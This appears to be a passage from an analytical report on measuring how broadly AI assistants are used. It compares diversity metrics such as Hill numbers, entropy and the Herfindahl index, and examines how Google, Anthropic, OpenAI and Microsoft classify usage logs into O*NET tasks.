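Mistakes probably go unnoticed more often when one person hands over a wide range of tasks. People can usually spot mistakes in work from their own trade, but someone who hands over 40 tasks, most of them from other trades, often can't tell when the results are wrong.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists ask a similar question about whole technologies. In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg published an influential account of general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, which spread to most sectors of the economy, keep improving and make further inventions possible. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the first of these conditions as "broad applicability across industries" and concludes that AI meets all three. The change of wording matters because a technology can be applicable to an industry long before anyone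 there uses it.

In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey give two definitions of a general purpose technology that differ mainly in one phrase. The first requires that the technology "has many uses" across most of the economy, and the second that it "is widely used" there. Electricity meets both definitions, but the three-masted sailing ship meets only the second, because much of the economy relied on it for a single use, transport. Bekar and colleagues prefer the second definition for economic modelling, but the first corresponds to breadth of use.

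A technology does not qualify under either definition on potential alone. Hydrogen fuel cells have many of the right characteristics, but Bekar and colleagues exclude them because nobody has made them efficient enough for wide adoption. They also exclude the felt-tip pen, which has many uses but also many close substitutes.

Economists do not require a general-purpose technology to have large effects on the economy as a whole. Lasers are used in astronomy, shops and hospitals, yet they fitted into the existing economy without much disruption. If economists made disruption part of the definition, they could no longer ask whether general-purpose technologies always cause it. The same objection applies to defining a general AI system by its revenue, since nobody could then ask whether broad use makes money.

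### Hard cases

People use a search engine for a wide range of subjects, from tax rules to tropical fish, but they give it only one task, which is to find relevant pages. They do the reading and deciding themselves. Counting their goals as tasks would credit the engine with work it doesn't do, such as filing tax returns. If the engine also writes summaries or books flights, those count as additional tasks.

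Software that is part of almost every application, such as encryption or data-formatting code, can still have few uses. SHA-256, a function that reduces any file to a short fingerprint, is part of virtually all complex modern software. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use it as an example of successful specialisation, because doing only one thing made it easier for researchers to study thoroughly over decades. A usage-based measure should count the task a component performs and ignore the purposes of the products that contain it. By the same rule, the language model on the social media platform gets credit only for translation.

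A chess program with a billion users would be extremely popular but have almost no breadth. A detailed list of tasks might separate playing a game from analysing a finished one, but all the entries would still be about chess. Capability-based measures also count such a program as narrow. Morris and colleagues, for example, classify the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow.

**A highly able model that is never released** may still have broad use if the developer's own staff give it hundreds of kinds of task, but records of public use would miss all of it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos came close to this case in April 2026, when the company gave it only to selected partners for security work. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, described it as a general-purpose model whose skill at finding software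 flaws had persuaded Anthropic to give the industry time to prepare. Anthropic's announcement of the later Mythos 5.1, on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, still limits access to a small set of vetted organisations. A model restricted in this way can be very general in ability while its use outside the company is narrow.

**One product built from many narrow models.** Suppose an assistant passes each request to one of 50 specialist models. Tomašev and colleagues describe systems like this, in which a routing module chooses the expert for each input. People hand their tasks to the assistant, so it is used broadly even if each specialist is used narrowly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, imagine an agent that is asked to play chess and downloads a chess engine to do it. Chess should also count among the tasks handed to that agent. Excluding products because their parts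 are narrow would eventually exclude every system, since any computation can in principle be built from very simple operations, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues note.

An agent may also divide a job among other agents. Someone who asks an agent to organise a house move has handed over one task, even if the agent creates 40 smaller ones. If the smaller tasks also counted, a system would look more general whenever its designers made it split work more finely.

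### Whether deployment belongs in the definition

Morris and colleagues want to keep deployment, the release of a system for people to use, out of the definition of AGI. Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. A definition of AGI should classify systems by what they can do.
2. A demonstration that a system performs the required tasks to the required standard is enough to show what it can do.
3. Legal, social, ethical and safety concerns can prevent the deployment of a system that has passed such a demonstration.
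4. A definition that required deployment would therefore exclude some systems for reasons unrelated to what they can do.
5. So deployment should not be part of the definition.

Cost could be another obstacle in step 3, since a system may be able to do a job but cost more than a person would. Morris and colleagues illustrate the argument by distinguishing a system that could replace workers from one that has replaced a certain share of them, since only the second must have been deployed.

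Events in June 2026 fit steps 3 and 4 closely. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos, to the public when the US government ordered it to prevent foreign nationals from using its latest models. The company took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply (Newsday, 2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned at the start of July. Public use of Fable 5 fell to zero while it was offline, but it would be strange to say that the model had become less capable.

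Step 2 is more doubtful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody will know whether AI could do most jobs in practice until it is in use everywhere, because no test can reproduce the complexity of real work. For example, they say an AI system can't do a medical researcher's job unless people let it run large experiments on patients, which they shouldn't, however able it is. So they think OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", describes the state of the world rather than a system. They don't recommend definitions based on impact either, because these can't help anyone anticipate the effects of AI before it has spread.

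Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, deliberately chose a milestone that depends on deployment. It is a population of AI systems, with the power plants, factories and robots to support it, that could keep copying itself if every human died. AI with the necessary abilities could still miss the milestone if people were running the power plants. Cotra calls this dependence "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and thinks anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about the future in an important way. Her reasoning is much less convincing for medicine or law, where regulation can delay use far longer than in the AI industry.

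Morris and colleagues are right to leave deployment out of a definition of ability, but their argument is no reason to leave it out of a measure of use. A hospital inspector deciding which wards to visit needs to know which tasks staff give an AI assistant. The inspector also needs to know if a law has kept staff from using it for prescriptions, or if its price has kept it off most wards. The obstacles in step 3 make it harder to measure what a system can do, but they help determine its role in the world.

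Keeping the two definitions separate also lets researchers study how ability and use are related. They can count the able systems that go unused and the tasks people hand to systems that do them badly, which would be impossible if either definition included the other. Measurements of use depend on when and where they are taken. Fable 5 had public users on 11 June 2026 and none on 13 June, so any figure for its breadth of use needs a date and a population.

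## How to put a number on breadth

Once researchers have fixed a date and a population, they can use the usage logs to list the tasks and each task's share of all use. Measuring breadth means reducing those shares to one number. Suppose debugging programs makes up 60% of system A's use, and 40 small tasks make up 1% each. System B has ten tasks at 10% each. Some formulas rank A as broader because it covers about four times as many tasks, while others rank B as broader because most of A's use is a single task.

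In the formulas below, p_i is task i's share of either users or messages, and the shares add up to 1. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT Enterprise, calculates both kinds of share. In that study, legal and regulatory work reaches many users but takes up comparatively few messages, so its share of users is larger than its share of messages. Since one person can do several tasks in a week, user shares add up to more than 100% and need rescaling before they go into these formulas.

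### Counts and shares

A has 41 distinct tasks and B has 10. This count gives a task requested once the same weight as one that fills most of the day.

Coverage compares the count with a fixed list:

coverage = (tasks seen at least t times) / (tasks on the list)

With t = 1 and O*NET's 18,838 task statements as the list, A's coverage is 0.22% and B's is 0.05%. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) matched 177,000 software tools for AI agents to O*NET tasks, and found at least one tool for 2,060 tasks but ten or more for only 766. Coverage in that study is therefore about 11% if one tool is enough and about 4% if ten are required.

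The top-ten share adds up the ten largest values of p_i, and a lower figure means broader use. It is 69% for A (60% from one task plus 9% from nine small ones) and 100% for B, so A looks broader again. Any system with ten tasks or fewer scores 100%, even if one task accounts for nearly all its use. The top-ten share also doesn't show how use is divided among the ten. A's share would still be 69% if its ten largest tasks had 6.9% each, instead of one having 60%. It helps to report the number of tasks as well. Anthropic (2026), for example, gave a top-ten share of 24% for Claude alongside a count of over 3,000 tasks.

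The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, runs from 0 when all tasks have equal shares of use to nearly 1 when one task accounts for all of it. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives 0.84 for the Claude app and 0.86 for the API. The coefficient measures unevenness rather than narrowness. B has a Gini of 0, but so does a system that people use for only one task. If the calculation also includes every O*NET task that nobody requested, B's Gini rises to more than 0.99.

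### Entropy and the Herfindahl index

Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to guess which task the next request will involve:

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In A, program correction contributes 0.44 bits and the 40 small tasks together contribute 2.66, for a total of 3.10. B has 3.32 bits, so its next request is slightly harder to guess than A's.

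Diversity measured in bits is awkward to compare. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, illustrates this with an imaginary oil company that plans to destroy all wildlife on half of a group of 16 islands. The islands are equal in size, share no species, and are each as diverse as a community of four equally common species. The whole group is therefore as diverse as 64 equally common species, or 6 bits, and half of it is as diverse as 32, or 5 bits. The plan would destroy half the diversity. But by comparing bits, the company's lawyers could claim that five-sixths of it will survive, and the environmentalists' lawyers could claim that the doomed islands contain five-sixths of it.

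The solution is to convert entropy, H, into an effective number, 2^H, which is the number of equally common tasks that would have the same entropy. The effective number is 8.6 for A and 10 for B. The conversion also makes changes over time easier to understand. Tomlinson and colleagues found that the entropy of Copilot use rose by about 0.5 bits in nine months. Since 2^0.5 is about 1.4, the effective number of work activities rose by about 40%.

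The Herfindahl index comes from the study of market concentration:

Herfindahl index = Σ p_i²

The sum of the squared task shares is the probability that two requests chosen at random involve the same task. For A it is 0.6² + 40 × 0.01² = 0.364, and for B it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Its inverse is also an effective number of tasks, about 2.7 for A and 10 for B. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) uses this inverse to track the mix of tasks in AI-related job posts on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers.

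The inverse Herfindahl index can be far below the number of tasks. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana, 2025) analysed Claude's use across about 3,500 O*NET tasks. The mean and standard deviation it reports for the tasks' shares of use imply an inverse Herfindahl of roughly 140, so by this measure people's use of Claude was only as broad as if they had given it about 140 tasks equally often.

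### One formula for several measures

The count and the two effective numbers all belong to one family, the Hill numbers, which the ecologist Mark Hill introduced in 1973 to measure the diversity of species:

D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

The sum includes only tasks with some use. The parameter q sets how much rare tasks matter. At q = 0, every share becomes 1, so D₀ is the count of these tasks. At q = 2, a share of 0.01 becomes 0.0001 and barely affects the sum, and D₂ is the inverse Herfindahl. The formula is undefined at q = 1 because the exponent would be 1/0, but as q approaches 1, the result approaches the effective number from entropy. As q grows without limit, D_q approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

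| Measure | Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks (D₀) | How many kinds of task do people give the system at all? | 41 | 10 |
| Coverage of O*NET | How much of a fixed list do those tasks make up? | 0.22% | 0.05% |
| Top-ten share | How much of all use do the ten commonest tasks take? | 69% | 100% |
| Effective number from entropy (D₁) | How many equally common tasks would make the next request as hard to guess? | 8.6 | 10 |
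| Inverse Herfindahl (D₂) | How many equally common tasks would make two random requests match as often? | 2.7 | 10 |
| Inverse of the largest share (D∞) | How far does a single task dominate? | 1.7 | 10 |

B scores 10 at every q because its tasks are equally common. A's score falls as q rises, and drops below B's at about q = 0.92. Such crossings are common in real data. Leinster cites a survey of marine life at 16 sites off Norway, where the curves cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites.

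### Merging and splitting tasks

Suppose the next level of the task list groups A's 40 small tasks under one heading, such as office administration. A now has two tasks, with 60% and 40% of its use. Its count drops from 41 to 2, and its top-ten share rises from 69% to 100%. The effective number from entropy falls from 8.6 to 2.0, and the inverse Herfindahl from 2.7 to 1.9. If B's ten tasks stay separate, A no longer looks broader than B on any of these measures.

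A more detailed list can have the opposite effect. If it splits program correction into 60 kinds of repair with 1% each, A has 100 equally common tasks, so its effective number becomes 100 at every q and its top-ten share falls to 10%. If the list doesn't split B's tasks, A is broader than B by every measure.

For D₁, a rule that Leinster proves shows how much of a score comes from the finer level. The total equals the effective number of broad categories multiplied by a weighted average of the effective numbers within them:

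D₁ = 1.96 × (1^0.6 × 40^0.4) = 1.96 × 4.37 = 8.6

In other words, listing the office tasks separately multiplies A's breadth by more than four.

### Counting similar tasks as partly the same

All the Hill numbers treat two tasks as either identical or completely unrelated. "Recommending" an economic policy and "advising" on one therefore add as much breadth as recommending a policy and repairing a pump. In 2012 Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold published a version that allows for partial similarity. It needs a table Z in which Z_ij is the similarity of tasks i and j, usually from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical):

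D_q^Z = (Σ p_i · (Zp)_i^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)), where (Zp)_i = Σ_j Z_ij · p_j

The quantity (Zp)_i is the average similarity between task i and a request chosen at random. Leinster calls it ordinariness. A rare task can still be very ordinary if people often request similar tasks. When different tasks have nothing in common, (Zp)_i equals p_i and the formula reduces to the Hill numbers.

Suppose each pair of A's 40 office tasks has a similarity of 0.5, and none of them has any similarity to program correction. Each office task then has an ordinariness of 0.01 + 39 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.205, about twenty times its own share, and A's effective number at q = 1 falls from 8.6 to 2.6. Even a similarity of 0.1 would reduce it from 8.6 to 4.5, because each task's slight similarities to the 39 others add up.

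This version also changes much less when someone revises the task list. In one of Leinster's examples, three unrelated species make up 10%, 30% and 60% of a community, and biologists then decide that the most common one is really two species with 30% each. If the two new species are treated as completely dissimilar, D∞ doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, although nothing in the community has changed. If they have a similarity of 0.9, D∞ rises only to 1.75.

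The drawback is that somebody has to choose the similarities, and the choice can change the ranking. Leinster describes a count of butterflies in an Ecuadorian rainforest, in which the canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey when all species counted as unrelated. When species of the same genus were given a similarity of 0.5, the understorey was more diverse at most values of q. O*NET's hierarchy could supply equally rough scores for tasks, such as 0.5 for two statements under the same detailed activity. Leinster points out that the ordinary Hill numbers also rest on a choice, a similarity of 0 for every pair of different items, so they don't avoid the objection that 0.5 is arbitrary. For "recommending" and "advising", 0 is clearly a worse choice than 0.5.

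### Sample size

Researchers usually study a sample of a provider's logs, and rare tasks may be missing from it. The chance that a task with share p appears at least once in a sample of m conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

A task that accounts for one in a million conversations has only about a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and about a 1% chance in a sample of 10,000.

The sum of these chances over all tasks is the expected number of different tasks in the sample. Ten conversations from A would include 4.8 different tasks on average, and ten from B would include 6.5, so B would look broader even by a simple count. With 100 conversations from each, the averages are 26 for A and 10 for B. A's average passes B's at about 23 conversations.

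Dividing the number of tasks by the number of conversations doesn't correct for sample size. System A would average 0.26 tasks per conversation in a sample of 100 and 0.04 in a sample of 1,000, so it would look six times narrower in the larger sample. Colwell (2012) warns that nobody should rely on such ratios, because they seriously distort counts of species.

The usual remedy is rarefaction, which compares samples as if they were the same size. If one assistant's log has a million conversations and another's has 10,000, a researcher draws 10,000 at random from the larger log, counts the different tasks, repeats this many times and takes the average. The sum of chances above gives nearly the same answer without the repeated draws. *Rarefaction and Extrapolation with Hill Numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) extends the method from counts to the other Hill numbers.

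Rarefaction makes a comparison fair but can't reveal tasks that are missing from both logs. Ecologists also extrapolate to larger samples, though *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* advises against extending a count beyond two or three times the size of the smallest sample. The same paper reports that sample size affects the count strongly, the entropy measure moderately and the inverse Herfindahl weakly. *Diversity in Biology* (2019) explains that a higher q gives more weight to common species, which are hard to miss even in a small sample. A high q also reduces the error from misclassified conversations, which can add rare tasks that nobody requested.

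Coverage has the same weakness as the count. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) found that 0.4% of occupations had AI use in at least three-quarters of their tasks, whereas Handa and colleagues had estimated 4%. The 2026 paper used a smaller dataset and adjusted the number of conversations required per task to compensate. This adjustment is rougher than rarefaction, so it is hard to tell how much of the tenfold gap reflects a real difference in use.

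### The patent generality index

Economists were measuring generality by use long before AI assistants existed. In 1997 Manuel Trajtenberg, Rebecca Henderson and Adam Jaffe proposed an index for inventions, based on the later patents that cite them:

G = 1 − Σ s_k²

Here s_k is the share of citing patents in technical field k. A patent that inventors in chemistry, medicine and electronics all cite scores higher than one that only chemists cite. G is 1 minus the Herfindahl index, so it is the probability that two citations chosen at random come from different fields. With tasks in place of fields, A would score 0.64 and B 0.90.

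Trajtenberg and colleagues expected universities to do more basic research than companies, and university patents did score higher on generality. In a follow-up study of patents from 1965 to 1988, they found that university patents were more general than the average patent over the whole period, but their lead shrank over time.

Bronwyn Hall showed that the index is too low for patents with few citations. A patent with one citation always scores 0, and one with two can't score above 0.5, however widely useful the invention is. On average, a patent with N citations scores (N − 1)/N of its true value, so Hall's correction multiplies the result by N/(N − 1). Hall and Trajtenberg later pointed out that the index treats neighbouring fields as no more alike than distant ones. Citations are also weak evidence of use, because patent examiners add many of them.

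G's scale can also make a large increase in breadth look small. Going from 10 equally common fields to 100 raises G only from 0.90 to 0.99, while the inverse Herfindahl, 1/(1 − G), rises from 10 to 100.

### What a sound measure needs

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists conditions that ecologists have proposed for measures of diversity. A community of N equally common and completely dissimilar species should score N. Merging two identical species should leave the score unchanged, and making species more similar should lower it. Reordering the species should not change the score. If all species count as completely dissimilar, the Hill numbers are the only measures that meet these conditions, according to a theorem of Leinster's.

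The oil company example adds another condition. If two systems have equal use and the same pattern of shares but no tasks in common, combining them should double the score. It also helps if the measure changes little when a very rare task appears or disappears, since that often happens by chance.

| Measure | Ten equal, unrelated tasks score 10 | Combining two such systems doubles the score | A very rare task has little effect | Splitting a task into near-copies has little effect |
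|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Coverage | No | Yes | No | No |
| Top-ten share | No | No | Yes | No |
| Entropy in bits | No | No | Yes | No |
| Herfindahl index, patent index | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hill numbers at q = 1 or 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leinster and Cobbold's version at q = 1 or 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Leinster and Cobbold's version is the best choice when researchers can justify their similarity scores. Otherwise, D₁ is a reasonable default for comparing assistants, provided the task list and sample size are the same. D₁ weights each task in proportion to its use, while D₀ overweights rare tasks and D₂ gives them almost no weight.

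The best value of q depends on what someone wants to know. A security team looking for rare but dangerous requests needs the count, since a task with a one-in-a-million share has almost no effect on D₂. A manager deciding which kinds of work need a specialist reviewer would learn more from D₂, which is roughly the number of tasks that make up most of the work. Leinster recommends plotting D_q for every q, partly because this stops researchers from picking whichever value suits their conclusion. Anyone can draw that plot if the provider publishes each task's share, along with the task list and the sample size.

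## How usage logs become counts of tasks

Usage logs record conversations, so a provider has to convert them into tasks before anyone can calculate shares or coverage. Each step of the conversion can make usage look broader or narrower than it was.

Suppose a property manager pastes a letter into the Gemini app and asks for a shorter, politer version. The letter tells a tenant that the landlord will keep $240 of the deposit to replace a broken door, and it includes the tenant's address and bank details. After Gemini rewrites it, the manager asks whether a landlord can charge the full price of a 15-year-old door, and Gemini explains the rules on wear and tear. The manager has delegated some editing and asked a legal question.

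### From conversation to task

Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) describe how Google turns such conversations into tasks in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*. Their sample covers about 14.7 million interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026, in roughly equal numbers from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search and the free version of the Gemini API. They later weight the three sources by their real volume. They leave out requests that are shorter than ten tokens (words or pieces of words) or that Gemini didn't answer.

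Automatic filters remove the tenant's address and bank details, and random codes replace the identifiers in the log. A Gemini model then classifies the conversation as work or non-work, counting job hunting and study as non-work. If the tenant had pasted in the same letter, the conversation would count as non-work. Google matches non-work conversations to a list of daily activities from the American Time Use Survey rather than to O*NET.

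Gemini summarises each work conversation in a sentence or two about the main professional task, followed by a list of the specialised knowledge and tools involved. The summary of the manager's conversation might be "revise a letter to a tenant about a deposit deduction". The system then discards the full text of the conversation. Software converts each summary into a long list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and merges the closest ones into clusters. The manager's summary might join others about deposit letters.

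Google discards every cluster with fewer than ten different users, which leaves 550,407 clusters with an average of 27 interactions each. If only eight other people in the sample had asked for help with deposit letters, this step would remove the manager's conversation.

Finally, Gemini matches each remaining cluster to an O*NET task by picking one of 34 groups of occupations, then an occupation in that group, then one of that occupation's tasks. The system shuffles the options every time, because language models tend to favour options in certain positions. Every conversation in the cluster gets the same task, so if Gemini picks paralegal when the right occupation is property manager, they all get a paralegal's task.

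Anthropic built a similar clustering tool, Clio, but the providers' studies differ in what they count. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares the earlier studies of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot.

| Study | What counts as one unit | Level of O*NET | Tasks per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, ATLAS | A conversation, or a single API request | Task statement | One, shared by the whole cluster |
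| Anthropic, Handa and colleagues | A conversation | Task statement | One |
| OpenAI, Chatterji and colleagues | A single message, with the ten before it as context | Intermediate activity | One |
| Microsoft, Tomlinson and colleagues | A conversation | Intermediate activity | As many as apply |

OpenAI's method would count the letter and the legal question separately. If the manager had sent eight more messages about the letter's tone, editing would count nine times and legal research once. Anthropic's method would assign the whole conversation to one task. Microsoft's could assign it to both activities and count half a conversation for each.

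Tomlinson and colleagues also preferred the intermediate level because Microsoft doesn't know its users' occupations. More than 30 occupations have their own task statements about programming, and a classifier can't reliably choose between them. Only one of the 332 intermediate activities covers programming.

### Checking the labels

Google's labels are hard to check because users rarely mention their occupation and almost never say which O*NET task they are doing. Iscenko and colleagues therefore had Gemini invent 16,050 work requests and 2,751 non-work requests, each from a known category. Some were short fragments, and others had typing errors or messy attachments. The classifier that separates work from non-work was right 93.7% of the time. The researchers also ran the requests through the rest of the system and checked how often the category assigned to a cluster matched the most common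 known category among its requests.

In a separate check, three Google reviewers looked at 120 real work clusters. They judged whether each label fitted most of the activity in its cluster, or came close enough that the mismatch wouldn't significantly distort the cluster's economic interpretation.

| Level | Number of options | Correct on invented requests | Reasonable according to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
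| Major occupation group | 23 | 72% | 96% |
| Occupation | 1,016 | 42% | 93% |
| Task statement | 18,797 | 23% | 86% |

The invented requests may be too easy to classify, since Gemini both wrote and classified them. They may also be too hard, because a request written for one task can fit another better. People struggle with such categories too. Iscenko and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which 42% of workers disagreed with their employers about which detailed occupation the worker had.

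The reviewers' 86% is reassuring for a study of wages, where confusing two similar tasks makes little difference, but such errors matter more when counting tasks. If Gemini files the deposit letters under the wrong one of two similar statements, the count may include a task nobody requested and omit the one that was requested.

Iscenko and colleagues reply that whether a task occurs at all is a more robust measure than how often it occurs. This is true of common tasks, which will usually be counted even if Gemini mislabels many of their clusters, but much less true of rare ones. ATLAS counts a task as used if at least 25 people bring it to Gemini, so a single mislabelled cluster with 25 users is enough for an unused task to be counted as used.

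Microsoft's researchers compared their classifier's labels with those of three people who labelled conversations without seeing its output. This is a stricter test than asking people to approve a label they have been shown.

### How the steps change breadth

Summarising makes use look narrower when a conversation contains more than one task. The manager's legal question would probably be left out of ATLAS, because the summary describes only the main task. If people often add an unusual request to a common one, many of the unusual requests will be left out too.

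The ten-user minimum removes rare uses. Suppose 900 people in the sample bring Gemini 100 unusual tasks, with nine people for each, and every task forms its own cluster. All 100 tasks would be dropped, whereas a single task brought by all 900 people would be kept. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum makes them underestimate the diversity of languages, and that some occupations may be missing from the data because too few workers in those occupations appear in it. The minimum protects privacy, but it also hides some of the uses a security team would most want to know about.

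OpenAI (2026) also withholds figures for small groups in Signals, its regular publication of ChatGPT usage data. As a further protection, it adds small random errors to the statistics so that nobody can reconstruct the underlying data.

Tomlinson and colleagues count an activity as covered if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. When they tried minimums from 0.001% to 1%, the share of workers with a given amount of covered work changed greatly. They concluded that usage data can show which occupations have more coverage than others, but can't reliably show the absolute amount of coverage.

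The dates of a sample can also affect which tasks are counted. ATLAS's two-week sample included the US tax deadline of 15 April. Anthropic (2026) found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. A sample from that week could therefore include tax tasks that would be too rare to count in another month. Anthropic's earlier reports each used a seven-day sample, but the company now samples some conversations every day.

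**Agents can make one job look like several.** Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a fault on a payments page. The agent searches the files, edits a program, runs a test and writes a note about the change, making a separate API call for each step. The log may then show four tasks, although the developer delegated only one. If every job followed this pattern, the effective number of tasks would be 4 instead of 1.

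According to the March 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report*, Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks. Coding's share of API traffic grew between November 2025 and February 2026, but the share held by the ten most common tasks stayed roughly flat because the calls were spread over many categories. ATLAS has a similar problem, since it counts each API request separately.

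Counting whole sessions avoids this splitting, and Anthropic did so in a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. But a long session may contain several unrelated jobs, so this method can understate breadth if each session gets only one label.

Work can also move from one log to another. As coding moved from the Claude app to the API, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of the app's usage. The app therefore looked broader partly because people were doing some of its most common work through the API instead.

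The number of tasks counted in each period can fall, but a cumulative count can't. If people give an assistant tasks A and B in January, B and C in February, and only B in March, the monthly counts are 2, 2 and 1, but the cumulative counts are 2, 3 and 3. Anthropic estimates from all its samples combined that 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude. ATLAS's figure of about 30% for Gemini covers one fortnight and includes only tasks with at least 25 users, so the difference between the two figures isn't evidence that people use Claude for a broader range of tasks.

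### Asking workers instead

In a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in August 2026, Bick and colleagues asked workers directly what they use AI for. The researchers used four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 people in each round. They weighted the answers to match official figures on demographics, employment and occupations.

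Nobody could answer questions about thousands of tasks, so the researchers began with each worker's occupation. Workers typed in their job title, and software matched it to an official occupation. The workers then saw the ten most important detailed work activities for that occupation. They selected the ones they did in their job and the ones they regularly used generative AI for. On average, they did 4.7 of the activities shown.

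To compare the survey with the logs, Bick and colleagues grouped the data from both into O*NET's 332 intermediate activities and calculated each activity's share of AI use. The table gives the correlations between those shares, along with three measures of concentration.

| | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the survey | – | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Correlation with ChatGPT | 0.11 | – | 0.38 | 0.26 |
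| Correlation with Claude | 0.34 | 0.38 | – | 0.08 |
| Correlation with Copilot | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.08 | – |
| Share of the most common activity | 4.1% | 15.1% | 16.7% | 23.2% |
| Top-ten share | 22.2% | 53.0% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

All the correlations are below 0.4, and use looks much broader in the survey than in any of the logs. Bick and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises because the classifiers aren't given the user's occupation. Many O*NET entries combine an activity with its purpose. For example, when an economics professor analyses data for a research project, the right entry is "Research topics in area of expertise". A classifier given only the conversation may choose a general entry about analysing data, which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

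Entries with generic titles therefore collect conversations from every kind of job. "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT use, but O*NET lists it for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit at work do so as part of something else, such as preparing a report. In the survey, editing accounts for only 0.1% of AI use, and the most common activity is "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures", which is almost absent from all three logs.

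The low correlations overstate the disagreement because they depend heavily on a few very large activities. A single activity accounts for at least half of the squared difference between the survey and each provider. When the activities are compared only by rank, from most to least common, the correlations rise to between 0.35 and 0.69.

Classification can't explain all of the disagreement either. If classifiers only confused similar activities, merging the 332 activities into nine broad ones should remove most of the disagreement. The correlation between ChatGPT and Claude rises to 0.94, but the one between the survey and Copilot reaches only 0.20. The products have different users, and the data come from different times. The Copilot conversations date from 2024, the Claude data come from a March 2025 release, and the survey continued until May 2026.

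The logs also measure a different quantity. Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about a task as a product:

C = ω · a · n

Here ω is the task's share of all work, a is the proportion of that work for which people use AI, and n is the number of chats each use takes. Suppose planning is 10% of all work, people use AI for 20% of it, and each use takes one chat. Debugging is 2% of all work, people use AI for half of it, and each use takes ten chats. The log will contain five times as many chats about debugging as about planning, although people use AI twice as often for planning.

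The survey's top-ten share of 22% probably overstates breadth, however. If a worker uses AI for programming all day and for budgets once a week, the survey gives both activities the same weight. It also shows workers only activities from their own occupation, so generic activities are unlikely to reach a large share. The true top-ten share is probably between the survey's 22% and the logs' 46% to 61%.

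Logs include much that this survey misses. They cover tasks outside a worker's top ten, which may include the property manager's legal question, and tasks that used to belong to someone else's job. They also show what people use AI for in private life, how often they use it, and what people outside the United States do with it. But the survey includes people who don't use AI, and it isn't limited to one company's products.

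### What the logs leave out

Published figures omit many company accounts. Handa and colleagues' study of Claude excluded accounts provided by employers, as did the ChatGPT study that Bick and colleagues used, although Anthropic and OpenAI have since released some data on business use. OpenAI's Signals began with consumer accounts only, and it leaves out anyone who gives an age under 18 or opts out of training on their data. ATLAS can't classify paid API requests, or any API requests from most of Europe, because Google doesn't log their text. It also excludes Google Workspace, the company's office software, where people presumably do a good deal of ordinary office work.

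Usage logs also miss the tasks people give to open-weight models. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, and the developer gets no record of what they do with it. If a hospital used such a model for several hundred kinds of task, none of them would appear in a provider's figures.

Use inside the AI companies is mostly missing too. ATLAS excludes Google's internal accounts, so it can't show what the company's staff delegate to Gemini.

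Providers also choose what to publish. Bick and colleagues had to leave Gemini out of their comparison because Google hadn't released its task-level data. Outsiders also can't calculate Gemini's effective number of tasks without that data.

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design and run their own studies of Claude's usage data, which it believes no AI company had done before. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists the groups as a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic chose the groups, and they worked through its analysis tool, so access to the logs still depends on Anthropic's permission.

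## What the usage studies have found

Between early 2025 and 2026, the share taken up by the ten most common tasks fell, both in what people ask the Claude app to do and in the work they bring to ChatGPT. It rose in Claude's API traffic, most of which comes from companies' own software.

| Product | Task list | Top-ten share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude app | O*NET task statements | 21% (January 2025), 23% (August 2025), 24% (November 2025), 19% (February 2026) |
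| Claude API | O*NET task statements | 28% (August 2025), 32% (November 2025), 33% (February 2026) |
| ChatGPT, work requests from individual accounts, average of 74 countries | 165 intermediate activities | 56.0% (first quarter of 2025), 51.1% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Bing Copilot | 332 intermediate activities | 60.8% (2024) |

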